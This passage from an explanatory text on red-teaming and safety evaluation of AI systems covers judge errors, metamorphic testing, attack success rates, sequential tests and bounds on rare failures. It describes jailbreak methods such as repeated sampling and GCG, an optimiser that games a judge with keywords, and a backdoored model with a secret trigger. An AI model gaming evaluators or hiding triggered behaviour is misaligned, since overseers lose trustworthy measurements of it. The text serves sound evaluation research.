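Adding more judges helps less than one might hope because their errors are not independent. If they were, and two judges each wrongly flagged 2% of good outputs, both would flag only about four of the 9,990 good outputs in the earlier example. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and still did not match the human labels.

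An opponent that learns can exploit a judge's errors more thoroughly than random variation can. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* trained a prompt-writer to get false statements out of GPT-3. When the judge was a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false statements, with an accuracy of 75–78%, the prompt-writer learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably labelled as false. The researchers then built a judge from 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labelled as true, false or neither. With this judge, the prompt-writer produced prompts about American politics, and GPT-3's replies touched on topics that often attract misinformation. This was closer to the researchers' goal, although a reply about a political topic isn't necessarily false.

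A search for failures can look more successful than it is. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used a language model to rewrite prompts until they drew out insecure code or help with cyberattacks. An automated judge rated every attack successful against all four models tested. Human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%, though they checked one run and the judge's figures came from three.

Developers who improve a system by raising its score from a judge have the same problem in reverse. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a program that rewrote an agent's instructions raised the score by making the agent begin every explanation with a paragraph full of keywords the judge favoured, but the explanations did not improve. The researchers had also adjusted the judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 cases, but agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54.

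The best protection against false counterexamples is a check that the search does not use, such as a person who reads the flagged outputs or a sample of them. A second automated judge can help if the search never uses its scores, but it may make some of the same errors as the judge used in the search.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Sometimes no judge can tell whether a single output is correct, because nobody has worked out the answer. *Metamorphic testing* instead compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, a tester who can't check a program's square of 7,919 can still run the program on −7,919, which has the same square. If the two results differ, at least one is wrong.

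A *metamorphic relation* links a relation between inputs, Rᵢ, to a relation that should then hold between outputs, Rₒ. For a system f and two inputs, it is the statement

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

In the example, Rᵢ is x₂ = −x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁).

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, apply metamorphic testing to tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The input relation is that x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and the output relation is that the answers are the same. In one test, a version of GPT-4 answered "neutral", but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence followed. The tester knows from this alone that one answer is wrong. A person who read the sentences could see that "neutral" was right, because the text didn't establish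 that the man in it was performing, and he might have been playing at home.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on three models, all now well out of date. The outputs violated the relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

The tests used data with known answers, which showed what the method missed. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the model had answered the original question wrongly. A model passes if it makes the same mistake on both versions of a question. In another 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was right, so an ordinary test of that question would have found no error.

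The researchers then read nearly 1,000 of the violations and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They drew the same number from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may differ. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input. One relation requires the answer to stay the same when a word is misspelled, but the program turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are correct. A comparison of numbers, like the one for squares, doesn't have this problem.

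Cho and colleagues also re-ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times each, and 28% failed all ten times. Among the violations that people had read, 21% of the real faults failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad input. A garbled question is garbled on every run, so a failure caused by a faulty test can be easier to reproduce than a real fault. Reproducing a failure is therefore some evidence that the set-up worked, but it is not evidence that the input was valid.

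### Narrowing the claim after a failure

Even when a failure passes all these checks, the claimant can reply that the claim was never meant to cover such an input. The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined this reply in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), a dialogue set in an imaginary classroom. The pupils discuss a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

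One pupil offers a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single connected surface. The first pupil then joins two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) along an edge, giving one connected surface with a total of 3. Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. A solid shaped like a picture frame has a total of 0, and Delta adds another condition. By then the first pupil has sarcastically suggested ending the dispute for ever by defining a polyhedron as anything for which the total is 2.

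The teacher calls Delta's method *monster-barring* and rejects it, because it can remove any counterexample by changing a definition after the fact. These counterexamples need not be artificial. Lakatos notes that the mathematician Lhuilier thought of the hollow cube after seeing crystals with other crystals inside them.

Developers may claim that a system works "in normal use". If they decide what counts as normal only after seeing each failure, they can dismiss every failure as abnormal use.

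It is often right to narrow a claim after a failure, and Lakatos's later work suggests how to tell whether the change is fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory from a failed prediction by changing other assumptions, as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of these turned out to be true. For example, astronomers explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an eighth planet, Neptune, which was then observed close to its predicted position. They also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it was never found.

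Removing inputs from a claim's domain does not by itself produce a new prediction. To pass Lakatos's test, a claimant must therefore explain the failure in a way that predicts what will happen on untried inputs. It must also be possible to tell whether an input is excluded without looking at the system's output, or the new claim may be true by definition, like the pupil's sarcastic suggestion.

Some of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, for example, became unreliable after 150 moves. Suppose a developer responds by limiting the claim to games of at most 150 moves, because the training data contained no games longer than that. Anyone can check whether a game is within this limit without running the model. The explanation also predicts that a model trained on games of up to 200 moves would stay reliable for longer, which a tester could check. The new claim may still be false, so it needs a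 new search for counterexamples within the 150 moves. If the developer had instead limited the claim to "games that a sensible player might play", people could dispute whether each game that ended in an illegal move counted as a counterexample.

Fairly narrowing a claim after a counterexample still leaves the original claim refuted, and the claimant should say so, because some people may have relied on the part that was dropped. If the claim included the limit from the start, the input was never in its domain and is not a counterexample. The filter for implausible conversations in *GPT-Red* is acceptable for a similar reason, since it applies to every attack during the search. A developer who dismissed one embarrassing transcript as implausible after reading the reply would be monster-barring, which means redefining the domain to exclude a counterexample.

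## Claims about systems that answer differently each time

Most chatbots generate text partly at random, so a prompt that produces a forbidden reply on one run may produce a refusal on the next. A precise claim about such a system must include the number of tries it covers.

The *failure probability* p(x) of an input x is the chance that a single run of the system on x violates the property. It is either 0 or 1 if the system always gives the same output to the same input, but if the system samples its replies, p(x) can lie anywhere in between and usually differs from one input to the next. There are several ways to summarise these probabilities in a single figure for the whole system.

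The average, E[p(x)] for x drawn from Q, is the failure rate that a tester should expect after trying each input once. The maximum is the largest p(x) anywhere in the domain. The *worst of k tries* is the probability that at least one of k independent runs on a random input fails:

E[1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ].

When k is 1, this equals the average. As k grows, it approaches the share of inputs that can fail at all.

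### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A always fails on one input in 100 and never fails on the others, while system B fails 1% of the time on every input. A tester who tries each input once will find a failure rate of about 1% for both. If the tester instead tries each input 100 times and counts the inputs that fail at least once, A's rate is still 1%, but B's is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

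| Summary | System A | System B | A claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 1% | "People who ask once rarely get a bad reply" |
| Worst of 100 tries | 1% | 63% | "For most requests, asking 100 times will not produce a bad reply" |
| Maximum | 100% | 1% | "No input reliably makes the system fail" |

Neither system is better for every purpose. Someone who wants forbidden instructions would prefer B, because asking repeatedly will eventually get them. Someone with an honest question might also prefer B, because asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut its failure rate to about 0.03%, while A would still get the same 1% of questions wrong. But A's developer can search for the inputs that cause failures and block them, which wouldn't work for B because its failures aren't tied to particular inputs.

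A and B are the extremes for systems with an average failure rate of 1%, whose worst-of-100 figures all lie between 1% and 63%. An input that fails with probability p on each try has a 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. This chance rises steeply when p is near zero and then levels off, so the figure is higher when failures are spread thinly over all inputs than when they are concentrated in a few that always fail.

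A tester who tries each input once can't tell where in this range the system lies, but can find out with few extra runs. Trying 1,000 inputs once each would produce about ten failures in either system. Running those ten inputs ten more times each would then produce 100 failures from A and about one from B.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Published attack success rates often mix these summaries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats such a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate in a wider population of patients. The probability depends on the goals (which harmful requests an attacker might make, and how often), the conditions (such as the attacker's access and resources), the success criteria (what counts as a harmful reply) and the rule for combining several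 attempts at one goal. In an experiment, a list of prompts stands in for the goals and a judge for the success criteria.

They give two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires the underlying probabilities to be worth comparing. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with the standard treatment's three-year rate would not show which is better. *Measurement validity* requires each rate to accurately estimate its own probability.

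A comparison between two attacks, Generation Exploitation and GCG, breaks the first condition. Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt alone and varies how the model samples its words, while GCG appends a string of characters to the prompt. Generation Exploitation's developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, compared with 31% for GCG. But GCG got one reply per prompt, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, 392 tries will include a success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted the best result from 392 of the strings GCG built along the way.

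They then tested whether the settings themselves mattered. Using the same 100 prompts, they drew 49 replies to each prompt under each of the 49 settings. They also added two higher values of *temperature*, the setting that controls how readily a model picks unlikely words. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The worst-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

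The failure probabilities of individual prompts explain the difference. As the temperature rose, many prompts worked less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The model became less like A and more like B. So the attack's apparent power came mostly from combining random settings with many tries. The 7-billion-parameter model fits this explanation less well, because its one-try rate rose more clearly with temperature.

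In the same experiment, the model occasionally gave two slightly different replies to the same prompt even with sampling switched off, when it should have picked its most likely word every time. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect the cause was low-precision arithmetic together with the way the software split the model across several graphics cards. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that p(x) is 0 or 1 just because sampling is switched off.

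Repeating an unmodified prompt can rival sophisticated attacks. An earlier study of 17 attacks counted a prompt as broken if any of about 50 attempts worked, but it tried each unmodified prompt only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each of the study's 160 unmodified prompts 50 times on the 7-billion-parameter model, at a temperature of 2.0, and their judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on that model and most of the others less than 60%, though the earlier study used a different judge.

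That 83% needs some caution because, as with Best-of-N, more tries also produce more false flags. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies would flag at least one in a set of 50 about 64% of the time. Replies at such a high temperature may also be unusually strange. The result is good evidence that studies of this kind need repetition as a baseline, but weaker evidence that repetition alone really draws harmful content from five prompts in six. The same caution applies to the attacks that repetition was compared with, since they also had about 50 tries.

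Terms such as "top-1" don't specify which probability a paper is estimating. Suppose one attack template works on half of the goals and a second template works on the other half. Some researchers would report a 100% success rate because at least one template works for every goal. Others would report 50%, the rate of the best single template. The 100% figure is relevant to an attacker who can try both templates, and the 50% figure is relevant to a developer worried about one template spreading online.

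The second condition, measurement validity, fails when the prompts or the judge poorly represent what the test is meant to measure. In the study of 17 attacks, the "harmful" prompts about adult content included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about safety.

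A judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful models and still make one look worse. Suppose each model truly gives a harmful reply to half of the prompts. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, which researchers rarely do.

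They don't apply these demands to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, but the number of tries matters once someone uses the failures to calculate a rate.

### Prompts, replies and families

The same test can support different claims depending on whether failures are counted by prompt or by response. In its model card for the language model Claude 2 (2023), Anthropic reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with five responses to each prompt. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its responses was bad, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.24% to 1.2%. It could therefore be fair to say either that the model fails on about one harmful prompt in 80 or that about one response in 400 is harmful.

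Five responses per prompt also do not establish that the other 324 prompts are safe. A prompt that draws a harmful response 10% of the time will produce none in five tries about 59% of the time.

Benchmarks often give a model credit for getting a question right once, or at least once in several tries. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants, which deliberately makes the unit of testing larger than a single question. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

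The best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that to pass a family, a model must be correct on all four tries at each of its four questions. The best five passed an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

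The drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than chance alone would produce. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. So the failures must cluster in a minority of families, which makes the leading models fairly unlike system B. Kelly and colleagues found one such cluster, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these questions than on text.

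The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be simple, and the failure had to look absurd. Because the exam is a collection of known weak spots, a score of 97% doesn't mean that a model gets 3% of everyday easy questions wrong. The filter also lets in some questions by chance. If all five models failed on every question 1% of the time, about 18% of questions would pass it, because each question got 20 tries.

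It is not clear that people are perfectly consistent either. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores. Nobody tested whether a person would get 16 out of 16. The family score is still more relevant to someone who wants to run a task thousands of times without checking the results.

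### Refuting a claim about a rate

Suppose a developer claims that a system fails on at most 10% of requests drawn from Q. A tester draws 20 requests, tries each once and sees five failures. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the probability of five or more failures would be

the sum of C(20, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9²⁰⁻ⁱ for i from 5 to 20,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 requests fail. This comes to about 4.3%. At any true rate below 10% it would be smaller still, so the calculation covers the whole claim. Statisticians call this an exact binomial test. A tester who decided in advance to reject the claim whenever this probability fell below 5% would reject it here. With four failures the probability is 13.3%, and the claim would survive.

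The 20 replies have to be independent draws. Suppose the tester instead ran each of four requests five times. A system that always fails on 10% of requests and never on the rest would then have a 34% chance of failing on at least one of the four, which would produce five or more failures. Five failures would therefore be weak evidence against the claim, even with 20 replies.

The tester also has to fix the number of requests in advance. A tester who recalculates the probability after every reply and stops as soon as it drops below 5% would end the test after two failures in the first three replies, because the chance of that is 2.8%. If the true rate is exactly 10%, this tester wrongly rejects the claim within 20 replies 9.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for someone who checks only at the end. The error rate is higher because each check is another chance for an unlucky streak to end the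 test. With no limit on the number of replies, the tester would eventually reject the claim even though it was true. A developer who keeps testing until the results look good biases the test in favor of the claim in the same way.

Sequential tests let people stop whenever they like without this inflation. Many of them use an *e-value*, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. It works like betting against the claim at fair odds. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most 10%. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 3 after every failure and by 7/9 after every pass. These multipliers come from comparing a 30% failure rate with a 10% one (0.3/0.1 and 0.7/0.9). If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, and at lower rates it is less than 1, so the tester can't expect to profit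 when the claim is true. By a standard theorem, if the claim is true, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks.

Three failures in a row at the start would raise the stake to 27 and refute the claim. Five failures in 20 replies would leave it at 5.6, which isn't enough, but six would raise it to 21.6, which is. In this example, refuting the claim takes about one more failure than it would without the freedom to stop at any time.

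Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values to combine experiments of different kinds. In their system, POPPER, one language-model agent designs an experiment and another carries it out and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values together. To test whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal, it ran four experiments:

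| Experiment | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Common genetic variants | Failed to run | – |
| Rare genetic variants | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The figures fit κ = ½ if the failed experiment also multiplied the product by 0.5, as though its p-value had been 1. The final product is above 20, so POPPER rejected the hypothesis that ZAP70 has no such role at the 5% level. Like Coston's test, POPPER can support the scientist's own hypothesis but can't refute it.

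The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Each experiment has to test something that would be true if there were no effect, and in POPPER, language models judge whether it does. The agents must choose each experiment without having seen the data it will use, and their decision to stop can depend only on results they already have. Discarding a batch of replies because the results are disappointing breaks the same rules.

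An opponent that searches for bad inputs can also use e-values if the claim is about the maximum failure probability. For example, the claim may be that no input in the domain has a failure probability above 10%. If that is true, the average multiplier is at most 1 on every input, so the opponent may choose each input based on all the earlier replies. This would not work for a claim about the average failure probability over Q, because those inputs must be drawn from Q.

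Most runs in a search pass, and ten passes in a row shrink the stake to 0.08. The tester should therefore search first without tracking a stake, pick the most suspicious input, and start a new stake of 1 on fresh runs of that input. One of system A's bad inputs would refute the claim in three runs. System B satisfies the claim, so its stake would almost always shrink, whichever input the search picked. If the tester does this for ten suspicious inputs, each stake has to reach 200 instead of 20 to keep the overall chance of a false refutation at 5%.

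## What a search that finds no counterexample is worth

A search often uses up its budget without finding a failure. Depending on the search, this result can provide almost no evidence for the claim or prove it.

### Corroboration and severity

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that passing tests could ever establish a universal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, a theory whose predictions come true is "corroborated (but never verified)". Corroboration means only that someone made a serious attempt to refute the claim and failed. It does not show that the claim holds for every input in its domain, as a proof would, or make the claim more probable, as confirmation does in the usual philosophical sense.

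Popper thought science should not aim for probable claims, because the easiest way to make a claim probable is to narrow it. "The model never makes an illegal move" implies "the model makes no illegal move in these 1,000 games", so the narrower claim is at least as probable. But the general claim is more useful, and an opponent has far more chances to refute it.

Popper never fully worked out what makes an attempt at refutation serious. The philosopher Deborah Mayo addresses this problem in *Severe Testing* (2026), which sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been unlikely to pass the test so well if it were false. The *severity* of a test is the probability that it would have shown the claim to be false if the claim were false by a stated margin. A test that the system would almost certainly have passed even if the claim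 were false therefore provides almost no support, however many times the system passes it.

The same result can strongly support one bound on a system's failure rate and only weakly support a tighter one. Suppose a tester draws 520 inputs at random from a distribution Q and the system passes on all of them. If the failure rate were 1%, the sample would have contained at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99⁵²⁰, or 99.5%, so the claim that the rate is below 1% has passed a severe test. If the rate were 0.1%, that probability would have been only 41%, so the result is only weak evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

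### What critics object to

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, argue that Mayo's definition leaves out how specific a claim is. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month and another predicts rain on the 3rd, 4th and 7th. A success for the second theory is more impressive. Mayo replies that a claim is risky only in relation to a test, and that the test's error probabilities already include this risk. A forecast of exact dates is very likely to fail if the theory is wrong, so a theory whose forecast succeeds has passed a severe test.

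They also object that a test can be stringent only relative to some alternative. A single white swan is enough to prefer "90% of swans are white" to "all swans are black", but it takes a large sample to prefer it to "fewer than 80% of swans are white". Van Dongen and colleagues therefore favour the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another.

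Mayo answers that the alternative to a claim is always its denial, which covers every other possibility, and that comparing a claim with one weak rival makes evidence too easy to get. If a developer compares "this system fails on 0.1% of requests" with "this system fails on half of all requests", 20 clean replies give a Bayes factor of about a million in favour of the first hypothesis. But a system that fails on 1% of requests would also give 20 clean replies 82% of the time, so although the Bayes factor is correct, the replies are weak evidence that the failure rate is as low as 0.1%.

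The deeper disagreement is about whether it matters how a tester collected the data once the data are in. A Bayes factor is the same whether the tester fixed the sample size in advance or stopped when the results looked good. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this, and use severity earlier, to choose tests that are likely to yield strong evidence. Mayo thinks this misses the point, because severity should catch selective stopping and reporting. Mayo's worry seems more pressing for published safety results, since a developer who runs ten campaigns can choose which to publish. Announcing the plan in advance helps only if the tester keeps to it. Rubin (2025) argues that when a plan allows deviations, they inflate the error rate by an unknown amount, so readers still can't tell how severe the test was.

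According to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, another objection is that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for accepting a claim rises with it. So a fixed rule such as "accept any claim that passes with severity 95%" would not become fully reliable however much data the tester collected.

Very broad claims may be impossible to test severely. Newton's theory of gravity is false, but it passed tests for two centuries because general relativity predicts almost the same results in most of them. Mayo accepts that tests at any stage support only limited aspects of a theory. A model with a hidden trigger, which behaves well unless the input contains one secret phrase, raises the same problem. A thousand clean replies to ordinary questions severely test the claim that the model rarely fails on such questions, but they barely test the claim that it has no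 trigger.

### The likelihood ratio

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the weight of a clean result. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial finds a failure if the claim is false by the stated margin, and q₀ the chance that it finds one if the system is acceptable. The trial then comes out clean with probability 1 − q₁ in the first case and 1 − q₀ in the second. Each clean trial multiplies the odds that the claim is false by

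(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀),

and n independent clean trials multiply them by this ratio n times over.

Suppose an opponent finds a failure in 90% of bad systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A search that finds no failure then multiplies the odds that the system is bad by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A tester who thought the system equally likely to be bad or acceptable would now put the odds at 1 to 9, which is a 10% chance that it is bad. A tester who started from different odds would multiply them by the same 1/9 and end with a different result.

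If the claim is that the system never fails, an acceptable system has no failures to find, so with a reliable judge q₀ is 0 and the ratio is 1 − q₁. Since q₁ is also the severity of the trial, a clean trial with severity 90% divides the odds that the system is unacceptable by ten.

Two useless opponents show why both probabilities matter. The first sends "hello" to a chatbot 10,000 times and never gets a forbidden reply, whichever chatbot it is testing. Here q₁ and q₀ are both 0, so the ratio is 1 for each attempt, and all 10,000 attempts together leave the odds unchanged.

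The second opponent succeeds against every system. It might ask each chatbot to repeat a forbidden sentence that the request already contains, and count the repetition as a failure. Since q₁ and q₀ are both 1, a clean result never occurs, and a failure multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀ = 1, leaving them unchanged. The resulting attack success rate of 100% would be no more useful for identifying bad systems than the first opponent's 0%, however alarming it looked in a report.

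An opponent that beats every model can't distinguish the models that are good enough from the rest. But a valid counterexample from that opponent still refutes a claim that the system never fails, as it did for the 24 chess models.

Opponents between these extremes can be misleading too. Kaur compares the 90%-and-10% opponent with one that succeeds against 90% of bad systems and 85% of acceptable ones. Both succeed equally often against bad systems, but five clean trials from the second give slightly weaker evidence than one from the first. These rates are invented for illustration. To estimate q₁ for a real opponent, a tester needs known bad systems, such as ones with planted flaws.

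The formula applies to repeated trials only if they are independent. Suppose an opponent finds one kind of fault 90% of the time and never finds another, and bad systems are equally likely to have either. If acceptable systems never fail, five clean trials multiply the odds that a system is bad by about 0.5, because the half of bad systems with the second kind of fault pass every time. Treating the trials as independent, with the average q₁ of 45%, would give 0.55⁵, or about 0.05.

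### Zero failures in a random sample

With random samples, the calculation is simpler because nobody has to estimate the opponent's strength. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent draws from Q all pass, equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for medical researchers in 1983. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, produces a failure, the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The 95% means that the method gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this system's rate is below 0.57%, which would depend on what the tester believed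 beforehand.

The first column of figures in this table from Kaur uses the same formula to give the number of clean inputs needed to rule out each rate. The other columns give the number of clean inputs that would divide the odds of each rate against a rate half as large by 2, 10 or 100.

| Failure rate | At most a 5% chance of missing it | Odds divided by 2 | Odds divided by 10 | Odds divided by 100 |
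|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How far the odds need to fall depends on the stakes. If releasing a bad system does 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying a good one, and the odds start even, the last column applies.

If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the odds that the harmful-output rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 0.77 of what they were, so a tester who gave the higher rate a 50% probability would end at 44%. The same report of "no harmful outputs in 520 attempts" therefore provides much more evidence in the first case than in the second.

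A developer should not count on a result with no failures, though. A system with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 520 prompts only 7% of the time. Usually there will be a few failures, and the tester will have to judge whether there are too many, as in the binomial test.

Comparing two systems' failure rates takes many more prompts than putting an upper bound on one system's rate. Kaur estimates that it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight test suites in the paper is that large, and a comparison using AdvBench would detect the difference only 23% of the time.

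### Kaur's two theorems

Kaur turns this arithmetic into a boundary between rates that testing can handle and rates that it can't. Let N be the largest number of independent trials a tester can afford, r the acceptable rate as a fraction of the bad one, and τ the factor by which the clean result should multiply the odds. Each clean trial multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − rp), which for small p is close to 1 − p(1 − r). After N trials the odds have shrunk by roughly e^(−Np(1 − r)). Setting this equal to τ gives the boundary:

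p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

The first theorem is that some feasible number of clean trials gives the required evidence for any rate above p_min, and the second is that no feasible number does for any rate below it. Both follow because the ratio shrinks with every extra trial and moves towards 1 as failures become rarer. With N = 100,000 and r = ½, a clean result can halve the odds only if the bad rate is above about one in 72,000, and can divide them by ten only if it is above about one in 22,000.

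The derivations are sound, but the conclusions depend on their assumptions. The limit of 100,000 is a choice about budgets. Perez and colleagues put half a million generated questions to a chatbot in 2022, and a limit that high would move the first boundary to about one in 360,000. The failure rates in Kaur's examples are also assumptions. Nobody has good measurements of how often models give real help with biological weapons, for example, and Kaur doesn't claim that this category falls below the boundary.

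The theorems also hold only for a fixed judge. A stricter judge that also flags borderline replies raises the rate, which makes the category easier to test but changes the claim being tested. A judge that sometimes flags good replies will rarely go 100,000 trials without flagging something, so someone has to read the flagged replies.

Kaur's paper reports that when the bad rate is above about 0.13%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure, and that at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong. This comparison ignores which system the evidence favours. If the bad rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a tester should expect about five failures from a bad system and about three from an acceptable one. One failure is fewer than either, so it also favours the acceptable system. If the acceptable rate is half the bad one, a single failure in 520 prompts counts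 against the system only when the bad rate is below about 0.27%.

Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, which reduces the evidence further because a model that refuses one variation will usually refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. With families of ten and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. If all ten prompts in a family always gave the same result, there would be only 52 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%. Kaur warns that the adjusted number is a rough guide and recommends modeling the clustering to get a proper bound.

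A whole adaptive search campaign counts as one trial. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each chosen after reading the last reply, has made one attempt to break the system, and putting n = 100 into the formula would greatly exaggerate what a clean result shows. Kaur thinks counting each message as a trial is the mistake evaluators are most likely to make in their own favour. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. But a good campaign gives far more evidence than one prompt. A single clean campaign from the opponent with rates of 90% and 10% carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean random prompts that compare rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

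### Forecasting failures that the sample missed

A pass/fail result throws away information, because an input that nearly caused a failure counts the same as one that came nowhere close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses to predict how bad the worst input will be in a much larger sample. They measure the failure probability p of each test input, even if it is one in a million. For a specific forbidden reply, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate this in one pass without waiting for the reply to appear. The forecast then takes four steps:

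1. Draw a sample of inputs and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one input in 100,000.

On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest input in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The line then predicts an exponent of 2.67 for the riskiest input in 10,000, or a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, or about 1.7%. So even if every reply in the sample was clean, the line can predict that somebody among 100,000 users will send a prompt that causes the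 failure about one time in 60.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in samples. For many distributions, the far end of the tail looks like one of a few standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. The rule of three needs no such assumption, but it can only bound the average rate.

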